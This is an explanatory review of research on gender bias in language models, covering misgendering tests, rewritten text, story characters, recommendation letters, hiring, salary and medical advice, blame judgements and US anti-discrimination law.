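The simplest test of misgendering is to tell a model someone's pronouns and check whether it uses them. In *MISGENDERED*, each item began with a declaration such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a missing pronoun. The researchers recorded which of 11 grammatically suitable pronouns the model rated most likely. The models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns such as "xe". A random choice would be right about 9% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns.

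The rarity of neopronouns such as "xe" in training text probably explains much of the models' low accuracy on them. In one large collection of web pages used for training, masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as "xe" and its other forms. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to 64.7%. But most of the models tested were small and hadn't had the post-training that chatbots get.

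In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran an extended version of the test on five models in July 2025. The table shows the percentage of gaps each model filled correctly when given no solved examples.

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Eight neopronouns (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 95.3 to 98.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 92.9 to 100 |
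| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 64.9 to 85.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 49.1 to 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 1.2 to 70.0 |

Claude did worse on "he" than on any neopronoun, so rare pronouns are no longer the hardest for every model. DeepSeek's low scores probably reflect a failure to follow the format rather than misgendering, because a model that writes fluent English can surely use "he" for someone whose pronoun is "he". With a few solved examples in the prompt, its score rose to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they".

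*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports less encouraging results across 20 models, with even the most advanced rarely scoring above 50% on neopronouns. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both results may be right. Filling a gap just after a declaration of pronouns is about the easiest pronoun task a model could be given.

A name can also outweigh a pronoun. Tang and colleagues gave models sentences that paired names with pronouns and asked for the person's most likely gender, based on the pronoun. Claude answered "male" only 41.7% of the time when a woman's name appeared with "he", but answered "female" 91.5% of the time when a man's name appeared with "she". GPT-4o gave the answer that matched the pronoun at least 98% of the time in both cases. The scoring is a little too strict, since pronouns don't prove anyone's gender. But this error could easily affect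 a transgender man who has kept his old first name.

### Scoring methods that disagree

A researcher can score misgendering by comparing the probabilities a model gives different pronouns in a fixed sentence, or by letting the model write freely and checking which pronouns it uses. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted three existing tests to work both ways and ran them on six models. The two methods gave conflicting results for 20.2% of items.

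Agreement on the other 80% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each method finds misgendering in 10% of items, and the two sets of items have nothing to do with each other. The methods would still agree on most items:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A correlation accounts for this kind of chance agreement. On the items from *MISGENDERED*, the correlations between the methods ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun. So whether a model gave the wrong pronoun the highest probability in a test sentence barely predicted whether it would misgender the same person when it wrote freely.

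The automatic check on free writing looks only at the first pronoun, which may refer to somebody else. When the researchers read 2,400 generated passages, they found behaviour that the check could not detect, such as unnecessary gendered words, avoidance of pronouns and comments about the pronouns. For example, a passage that calls someone "they" and then "the actress" would pass the check.

### Misgendering in rewritten text

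Users are more likely to paste in a message and ask for a summary or a better version than to begin by stating anyone's pronouns. *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rewrite text, using 640 short English texts by 100 writers. Each text referred to its main character by a name, an occupation, a title or a kinship word such as "husband", and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy.

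When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the character less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender based on stereotypes, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". People described in more neutral terms, such as "healthcare worker", became "he" more often than "she". In one comic rewrite, a social worker of unstated gender became a "nice lady". The models also assigned genders to narrators, so someone who wrote about hunting became "himself".

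In a post about the research, Kotek concludes that models now misgender people less but readily assign a gender when the text gives none. Titles and kinship words caused more errors than names or occupations. For example, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a "Mrs. Thompson", yet kept "they" inside a quotation about her. Kotek suggests that developers have concentrated on occupations because the best-known tests use them, and that titles may have stronger gender associations. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference. "Mrs." indicates gender much more strongly than "nurse" does, so adding "she" to a text with no pronouns is hardly a misrepresentation, though replacing the author's "they" is a clearer error.

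Some mistakes came from assuming that couples consist of a man and a woman. One text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, so the rewrite probably turned a gay couple into a straight one. Errors like this and several other unplanned kinds, such as treating a singular "they" as a group, together affected 2.2% of the data.

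### Languages that force a choice

A chatbot can talk to someone in English for months without using a word that marks their gender, but in Polish, Hebrew or Spanish it may have to choose a gender in its first sentence. In Polish, "you did" is *zrobiłeś* to a man and *zrobiłaś* to a woman, and formal address normally requires *Pan* or *Pani*. Hebrew has separate masculine and feminine words for "you" (*ata* and *at*), and most present-tense verb forms differ too. Spanish has one familiar word for "you", but "welcome" is *bienvenido* or *bienvenida* and a lawyer is an *abogado* or an *abogada*.

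Spanish traditionally uses masculine forms for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown, which makes misgendering harder to identify than in English. A woman who reads *bienvenido* ("welcome") on a screen can't tell from the word alone whether it is a general greeting or a mistake about her.

A user's own grammar often shows which gendered forms to use for them. A Polish speaker who writes "I was" must normally choose between *byłem* (masculine) and *byłam* (feminine). Someone who writes *byłam* has in effect told the chatbot to use feminine forms, so a reply that addresses them with masculine forms misreads the message rather than guessing badly. Kotek also lists this kind of gender agreement as an important extra cue outside English.

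Writers can avoid some of these choices. Spanish allows *te damos la bienvenida* ("we welcome you"), and Polish present-tense verbs don't mark gender. Other solutions, such as printing both endings with a slash, are awkward in conversation. Non-binary speakers have fewer established options, so an instruction to "just use 'they'" has no simple equivalent in these languages. Some Spanish speakers use *-e*, as in *bienvenide*, but others dislike the ending or don't know it.

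### What misgendering does to people

In earlier research summarised by Tang and colleagues, transgender and non-binary people who were repeatedly misgendered had higher rates of distress, including anxiety and depression. Misgendering in healthcare and public services was also associated with less trust in those services and less access to them.

These findings don't show how much harm a chatbot does when it misgenders someone. People who are often misgendered probably face other hostility too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the misgendering itself. A wrong pronoun from software may also hurt less than one from a colleague who knows better. But a chatbot's mistake can end up in a medical summary or a reference letter, where other people will read it and perhaps copy it.

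The research is mostly about transgender and non-binary people, but others are affected too. A male social worker whom a summary calls "she" may just be annoyed, or he may have to explain the mistake to every new client who has read the summary. He is also likely to be misgendered, because the models in *ProText* followed occupational stereotypes.

### Who is missing from the stories

A model can also misrepresent a group by leaving it out. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four destinations, collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences, and recorded which pronouns the models used for the animal. They compared these with the stories of 1,327 people who had completed almost the same story for *The Pudding*, an online magazine. The table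 gives the percentage of stories in each category.

| Author | No gender | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 |

Only 513 of the 23,800 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those were about cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories. GPT-5.1 wrote far more male characters than the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily more balanced.

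Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but that figure compares the models' stories about all four destinations with a survey in which the animal always went to the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. Because the models avoided gender in these stories, they wrote about a fifth fewer male characters than people did and almost four fifths fewer female ones.

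The researchers suspect that developers have encouraged neutral language as a safeguard against bias. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis, since researchers can only test such models from the outside. Some of the stories may also be neutral because people often call an animal "it". Birds had no gender in 96.3% of the models' stories.

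People reading a story aloud may also assign a gender to characters the text leaves neutral. Publishers Weekly describes a 1987 study in which mothers read picture books to their children and called animals of unstated gender male 95% of the time. If parents still do this, they will often turn a story about "the bear" into one about a male bear. The prompts in the new study did not mention children, however, so a parent who asks for a bedtime story might get a different mix of characters.

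Models can overrepresent women in stories about people. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found this in stories that models wrote about workers in various occupations. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between the genders across 25 occupational groups. The animal stories therefore don't show that models leave women out of fiction in general.

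A model can invent equal numbers of women and men overall and still misrepresent who does which job. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined descriptions of imaginary workers in 41 occupations and found that models exaggerated real gender differences. If 75% of the people in a job are men, for instance, a model might make 95% of its imaginary workers men. Male nurses and female engineers would both be rarer in the descriptions than in reality.

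Non-binary people are largely absent from both kinds of story. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), they appeared about a tenth as often as expected from US Census figures. Only two of the 23,800 animal stories used "they" for a single animal.

### Letters of recommendation

A text can include people and still describe them in stereotyped ways. Much of the research on this distinguishes agentic language, which presents someone as a leader or achiever, from communal language, which presents them as kind and cooperative. Studies of letters written by humans have often found more agentic language about men and more communal language about women.

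Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, looked for the same pattern in letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early public model. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a female and a male version of each, and generated more than 10,000 letters. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. With both models, letters about men had a higher share of agentic sentences. Given the same career history, ChatGPT described a woman as "great to work with" and a man as "a standout in the industry". When ChatGPT added details not in the biography, the additions about women were less agentic than the rest of their letters.

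The paper emphasises that these differences are statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant in a sample of thousands of letters. If half the letters were about women, the reported statistics imply a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual letters vary. The two sets of letters would overlap heavily, and a reader could not tell from one letter whether the applicant's gender had affected it.

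These prompts stated the applicant's gender, so the results show what a model does when it is told the gender. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT only a name, and collected 1,400 letters for 200 names using six different requests. Women's names led to more communal or doubt-raising language for four of the six requests. Whether men or women received more agentic and achievement language depended on the request. Women's letters also scored higher for "clout", a measure of confident, high-status language, for five of the six, so the effect of the name didn't always match the stereotype.

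Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-5 and 30 descriptions of applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. Agentic words made up 2.15% of the letters for "Eric" and 2.11% of those for "Hannah", while communal words made up 0.88% for "Eric" and 0.86% for "Hannah". Neither difference was significant.

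Three other categories did differ: Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. In a second round, every applicant was called Alex and only the pronouns changed. None of those three differences recurred, though the women's letters now had more words about helping others. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain systematic gender differences, but the evidence is weak, because they made 30 comparisons in each round, and one or two would look significant by chance.

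The study was also too small to show that the problem has gone away. With 30 pairs of letters, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a gap the size of the one in the 2023 letters.

A model's stereotypes can also pass into what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 123 students wrote career plans for imaginary graduates whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used one that the researchers had secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes. Plans for men had a higher share of agentic sentences than plans for women. The gap was 11.7 percentage points without a chatbot, 3.2 with the neutral chatbot and 24.2 with the biased one. The biased chatbot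 made the plans for women less agentic and hardly changed those for men.

This shows that writers will adopt a strong bias, but it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots have one. The neutral chatbot's result suggests that a model might reduce people's own stereotyping. But each figure compares only about 20 essays about women with 20 about men, so the improvement over working alone could be due to chance.

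### How praise can stereotype

A warm colleague of either gender might be glad to be called "warm" in a reference, but the word becomes a stereotype when a model uses it because the applicant is a woman. A letter also has limited space, so each sentence about her warmth may replace one about her results. Likewise, if a model praises Joseph's leadership because he is a man, it may leave out the patience that would help him get a job teaching small children.

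Words such as "delicate" are a further problem because they praise a woman for seeming small or fragile. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) found many flattering descriptions of this kind. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 portraits of imaginary people from 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity, then looked for words that distinguished each group from a default. GPT-4 gave an Asian woman a "petite frame" that was "both elegant and unassuming" and let her avoid attention. It gave a white man pale skin that sometimes burned in the sun. Only the woman's portrait treats her body as a sign of her whole character.

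None of this is rude, so software that searches for insults or negative words would not flag it. A word that seems to contradict a stereotype can also reinforce one. The researchers found "independent" only in portraits of women, which suggests that independence is worth mentioning only when the person is a woman.

However, the method treats white people and men as the default and looks for what sets other groups apart, so it is poorly suited to finding stereotypes about white men. GPT's portraits also contained more words from lists of racial stereotypes than portraits that people had written, but this comparison covered only race, so it doesn't show that models exaggerate gender stereotypes more than people do.

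*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns in ChatGPT's stories about buying a car, going to college, applying for jobs and life in general. The researchers requested 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person". Men were often "the provider" or struggled with unemployment, while women's stories were about personal growth and self-discovery. Stories about non-binary characters focused largely on their gender identity. Misgendering was a common challenge, and one character liked a car because its versatility reflected "their fluid identity".

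The researchers then interviewed 25 people. Non-binary and transgender participants described some of ChatGPT's portrayals as condescending and stereotyped, and women pointed to emotional and traditional ones. Men had fewer concerns, though they noticed a lack of diversity. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but it shows that including a group doesn't satisfy its members if every character is there to represent the group.

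### Which of these are harms?

Suppose a chatbot gives Ashley a story with a heroine and Brian one with a hero. Many users would be pleased, and a parent might have asked for that. But the chatbot has guessed what Ashley wants from her name, and she may get only heroines without ever choosing them. The plot probably matters more than whether the character's gender matches the user's. Neither user loses much if both characters captain a ship, but the story typecasts Ashley if her heroine waits at home for the ship to return. In OpenAI's study, requests for stories produced more stereotyped differences between user names than other requests did.

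Researchers also disagree about neutral language. *ProText* always counts a rewrite as acceptable if it repeats "the nurse" or uses "they". A model that did the same in fiction would have no women in its stories, and Finkley and colleagues call this erasure. The two positions are compatible if the standard depends on the task. A summary is about someone who already has a gender, which the model may not know. An invented bear has no gender until the author chooses one, so no single choice wrongs anyone, but a pattern of almost never choosing "she" does.

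Neutral words can also misgender people. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that calling a transgender woman "they" after she has asked for "she" can be a slight, but they kept the rule because none of their texts involved such a case.

People disagree politically about whether misgendering is a harm that AI developers should try to prevent. The word is not neutral, because it defines the error by the person's own identity. People who believe that "he" and "she" should follow biological sex may regard a model that always uses people's declared pronouns as promoting a contested belief. Others regard using someone's pronouns as basic courtesy, and see refusing to do so as denying who that person is.

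In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One problem it cites is a model's answer that it would be wrong to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

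The order applies to what the government buys, and it doesn't specify which pronouns a model should use. Its example is also very different from most of the errors researchers have measured. A model can answer an absurd dilemma badly and still write accurate summaries, or the reverse. People on both sides could agree that a summary should not call a male social worker a "nice lady", because that gets both his sex and his gender identity wrong.

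## Does the inference change who gets jobs, pay or care?

A model that treats women and men differently when it ranks applicants, suggests salaries or advises patients can affect people's jobs, pay and care, as well as how they are portrayed. In most résumé tests since 2024, models have slightly favoured women, but in the main tests of pay they have favoured men. Models also tend to blame men more than women for the same behaviour.

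All these results come from simulations. Researchers gave models résumés, patients' messages or accounts of quarrels and recorded the answers, but did not observe an employer or doctor acting on them. In most of the hiring tests, the cue to gender was a name, sometimes with pronouns. Most of the tests of pay and blame stated the person's gender, so they show how a model uses gender but not how readily it infers it.

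### Which applicants do models prefer?

In one of the best-known studies, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models in 2024 on about 550 real résumés, using names associated with different genders and races. The models favoured men's names in 52% of tests, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), and women's names in 11%, according to HR Dive. Neither gender had a clear advantage in the rest.

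These were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. Software then ranks résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. No one prompts the model for a hiring decision, so the ranking may bypass much of the effect of post-training.

Studies that asked chatbots to judge applicants mostly found the opposite. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. It gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers published a later version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, and their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*, reports the same pattern in several leading models. The differences were small, at 1–2% according to *Robustly Improving LLM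 Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025).

In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found significant bias against men in seven of ten models, most strongly in healthcare jobs. They included any model that showed this bias in at least one industry, a threshold that is easier to meet when a study tests several. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that post-training meant to correct bias has overcorrected.

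A slight lean towards women would add only a fraction of a point to a score out of 100, but it could decide every close case when a model must choose between two applicants. In a 2025 study by David Rozado, models chose the woman in about 57% of such pairs. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that the order of the candidates also affected the choice.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on yes-or-no decisions about résumés. The table shows results for five of them. A positive number means men received "yes" more often.

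| Model | Men's rate minus women's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the older models, was the only one of the thirteen that significantly favoured men. The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini were too small to distinguish from zero. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied with the same résumés, Claude 3 Haiku would let through about 58 more women than men.

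The average gap is the net result of differences in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 pairs, favouring the man in 1,750 and the woman in 827. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the answers differed in roughly one pair in twenty. Some of those differences may be due to chance.

Models that favoured women also tended to favour Black candidates, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured White candidates. The paper suggests that post-training may have shifted both preferences together. That would fit Gaebler and colleagues' suspicion, but a correlation across thirteen models can't establish the cause.

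Comparing women with men also can't show whether a model raises one group's scores or lowers the other's, and it misses any effect that gendered names have on both groups equally. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. One Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either kind of name, and a DeepSeek model scored that applicant higher only with a woman's name.

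### How realistic detail brings bias back

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models that seem fair in simple experiments stay fair in conditions closer to real hiring. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest different genders and races. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. Under these conditions, the models' decisions were almost the same for women and men.

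The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, became biased in some of these settings. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The largest average gap in interview rates was 12%, but that covers both race and gender, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates.

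Praise for diversity on Meta's culture page doesn't seem to explain the bias, which remained about the same size when the researchers removed those passages. The bias also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Another possible explanation is that the added details made the models more selective. Imagine a model that scores candidates on a bell curve and gives women a bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation. If it accepts about 95% of candidates, nearly everyone is safely above the line and the bonus changes few decisions. If it accepts half, many candidates are close to the line:

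gap at 95% acceptance ≈ 0.1 × 0.103 ≈ 1 percentage point

gap at 50% acceptance ≈ 0.1 × 0.399 ≈ 4 percentage points

(The second number in each line is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off.) The same preference produces a gap four times as large. The models in the study did become more selective. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. By this calculation, that change would not quite double an existing gap, but Mistral's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. The added details therefore seem to have had their own effect.

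A test in which nearly everyone passes may miss a bias that would affect applicants for a competitive job. The realistic prompts still only approximated hiring, because they usually had no detailed job description and no employer made a decision.

Résumé studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. Wilson and Caliskan ranked documents by similarity, An and colleagues asked for scores, and Karvonen and Marks asked for a yes or no. The studies also used different models, and their prompts called for different degrees of selectivity. A finding that "AI favours women" or "AI favours men" in hiring may be true only for one combination of method, model and prompt.

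### When a model invents the experience

In those tests, the woman and the man had the same qualifications, but a model that writes a résumé can create a difference before anyone judges it. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write résumés for imaginary people with women's and men's names. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they used 32 names and 54 occupations to generate almost 17,300 résumés for each gender. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them less experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

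ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100 and gave the women's lower scores on average. It rated older men as better applicants but scored young men below young women. The lower average for women doesn't necessarily show a second bias, because a résumé with less experience could score lower even if the judge ignored the name.

The age gap probably comes from the models' training data. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles associated with men were also strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

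A real applicant would normally give the chatbot her own dates and jobs, so it would have less to invent. If she gives it only an outline, it is more likely to understate her experience, for example by describing ten years of work as if she were just starting out.

### Salary advice and estimates

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues asked four models what starting salary to request in a job interview in Denver, Colorado. The user stated their gender at the start of the prompt, as "I am a female" or "I am a male". The jobs covered five fields at junior and senior levels, and the researchers asked each question 30 times. In some cases, the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men.

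The paper emphasises that 111 of its 400 comparisons, or 28%, showed a significant difference. But only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and most of the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the 28% doesn't measure gender bias. Another test compared a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee" and found significantly higher figures for the man in 35 of 40 cases. This doesn't isolate gender either, because the two people also differ in ethnicity and migrant type.

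When users asked the same models whether their answers to test questions were correct, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's wherever the gender difference was significant. The models therefore did not treat women worse on every task. But they also accepted women's wrong answers more often, so a woman checking her work would be less likely to learn of a mistake.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested pay from the employer's side. They made female and male versions of 2,484 public résumés, in six racial and ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but one might come from "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", described as "understanding", and the other from "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", described as "technical". The titles and pronouns stated the gender,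 so the models did not need to infer it from the name.

The models estimated pay for each résumé while acting in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. GPT-4o mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 a year more for the man.

Because the wording differed as well as the stated gender, the researchers ran a second experiment on 300 résumés. They combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptions. With invented salaries, the calculation works like this:

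| | Descriptions from the female version | Descriptions from the male version |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $80,000 | $80,500 |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $80,400 | $81,000 |

Changing the stated gender adds $400 with one set of descriptions and $500 with the other, an average of $450. Changing the descriptions adds $500 or $600, depending on the stated gender, an average of $550. The two averages add up to the full $1,000 gap, so stated gender accounts for 45% of it.

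In the real experiment, the descriptions from the male version raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

The effect of the descriptions is harder to interpret. One version called the candidate a "people manager" and the other a "technical lead", and a model might reasonably estimate different pay for those roles. But if people tend to describe women with phrases like "people manager", women will get lower pay estimates even from a model that doesn't use their names.

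These gaps are small compared with some other effects of wording. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether an employee or an employer asked. Still, a 2% gap would add up over a career if later raises built on the first salary.

Women can therefore do better when a model selects candidates and worse when it estimates pay. This may be because a yes-or-no hiring question resembles the discrimination tests that developers try to pass, while a salary question may lead the model to predict what similar people earn, which would reproduce real pay gaps. But in the real conversations that Kearney and colleagues tested, Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men.

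### Treatment advice

Sex can be a good reason to give different medical advice, for instance when pregnancy is possible. To find bias, researchers have to look for changes in advice that the medical facts don't justify.

In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment. In some versions they swapped or removed words that showed the patient's gender, and in others they made the writing more hesitant or dramatic, or added typing errors. Models then recommended whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have further tests.

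These changes made the recommendations less consistent and less accurate, often in ways that would give patients less care. The recommendations also differed between women and men, and between patients a model inferred to be women and those it inferred to be men. That last comparison makes this one of the few studies to link an inferred gender to a decision about care.

As in the study of reworded requests, though, the wording itself may have caused the difference. A hesitant account of pain, for example, might make the symptoms sound less urgent. The models were answering test questions, so their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment.

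In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models were more sensitive than human experts to changes in gender and writing style.

### Who gets the blame?

People ask chatbots about quarrels with partners and colleagues, and similar judgements of people's behaviour could affect decisions in workplace complaints or online moderation. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge women and men by the same standard. Its test, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour, such as spending shared money without permission. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

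All ten models were harsher on men. The table shows how often five of them put the blame entirely on the user, in percent.

| Model | Man, close relationship | Woman, close relationship | Man, public conflict | Woman, public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
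| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |

Across all ten models, the gap averaged 23 percentage points in close relationships and 6 in public conflicts. Men also received more condemning words and more lecturing, while women received more sympathy and more possible explanations for their actions.

A real difference in danger may not fully explain the pattern. The same threat may be more frightening from a man, and some of the scenarios involve physical coercion, but the pattern also appeared in scenarios about money, privacy and careers. In public conflicts, GPT-5.4 treated the man's and the woman's behaviour as equally serious, with an average of 2.42 out of 5 for each, but used more condemning words for the man.

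Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers, so the scores themselves could be biased. When GPT-5.4 scored them instead, the gap had the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender agreed with Gemini's verdicts 76% to 83% of the time. The bias therefore seems to be mainly in the answers rather than in the scoring.

A more serious complication is that the relationship scenarios changed the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend when they changed the user from a man to a woman. A model might therefore be harsh because the person who did wrong is a man or because the person harmed is a woman.

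In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female writer and a man or woman on the other side, so the effect of each person's gender could be measured separately. Pronouns and words such as "boyfriend" made both genders explicit. Four models then decided whether the writer was to blame.

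The gender of the other person mattered more than the writer's. Making the writer a woman lowered the writer's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the cost. Three of the four models blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend but not when the partner was a boyfriend.

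That example also changes a gay couple into a straight one, but orientation can't explain the overall result. When the writer was a woman, changing her partner from a man to a woman made a straight couple lesbian, and blame still rose by a similar factor.

The odds make the effect sound more common than it was. Most posts had a clear answer, and changing a gender altered 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts. Some of those changes went against women, so the net shift in women's favour was 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons.

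This bias disadvantages men in two ways. A man gets slightly more blame for what he does, and someone who treats a man badly is more likely to be excused. The bias doesn't help every woman, because a woman who has quarrelled with another woman is also more likely to be blamed. In some posts, a model switched to blaming the writer when the other person was changed to a woman. Reddit users had blamed the writer in a larger share of these posts than of posts overall, so in some cases the model's mistake may have been to excuse the writer when the other person was a man.

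### A null result that needs care

Some judgements may show no gender bias. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, asked 14 models how likeable six imaginary employees seemed, then swapped the employees' names and pronouns, changing "Dominic" to "Dominique", for example. The average rating was 4.22 out of 7 before the swap and 4.21 after. Ratings from a separate group of 198 people also showed no significant difference.

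This comparison could have missed a general preference for women, because the original and swapped sets each had equal numbers of women and men. If every woman had received an extra half point, both averages would have risen by the same amount and the difference between them would still have been zero.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers described one person, Alex Wilson, with "he", "she" or "they" and changed nothing else. The average ratings were 5.39, 5.28 and 5.32, and the differences were not significant. This is better evidence of equal treatment, but it comes from a single description. The models did not have to give anyone a job or decide who was at fault in either test.

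### What the law says about perceived sex

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from refusing to hire people, or paying them less, because of their sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer who fires someone breaks this law if it would have chosen differently had the person been of a different sex. This resembles a counterfactual test, but a court must decide about a particular person, not an average over thousands of résumés. Title VII protects men as well as women, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court rejected a rule that required extra evidence from members of majority groups.

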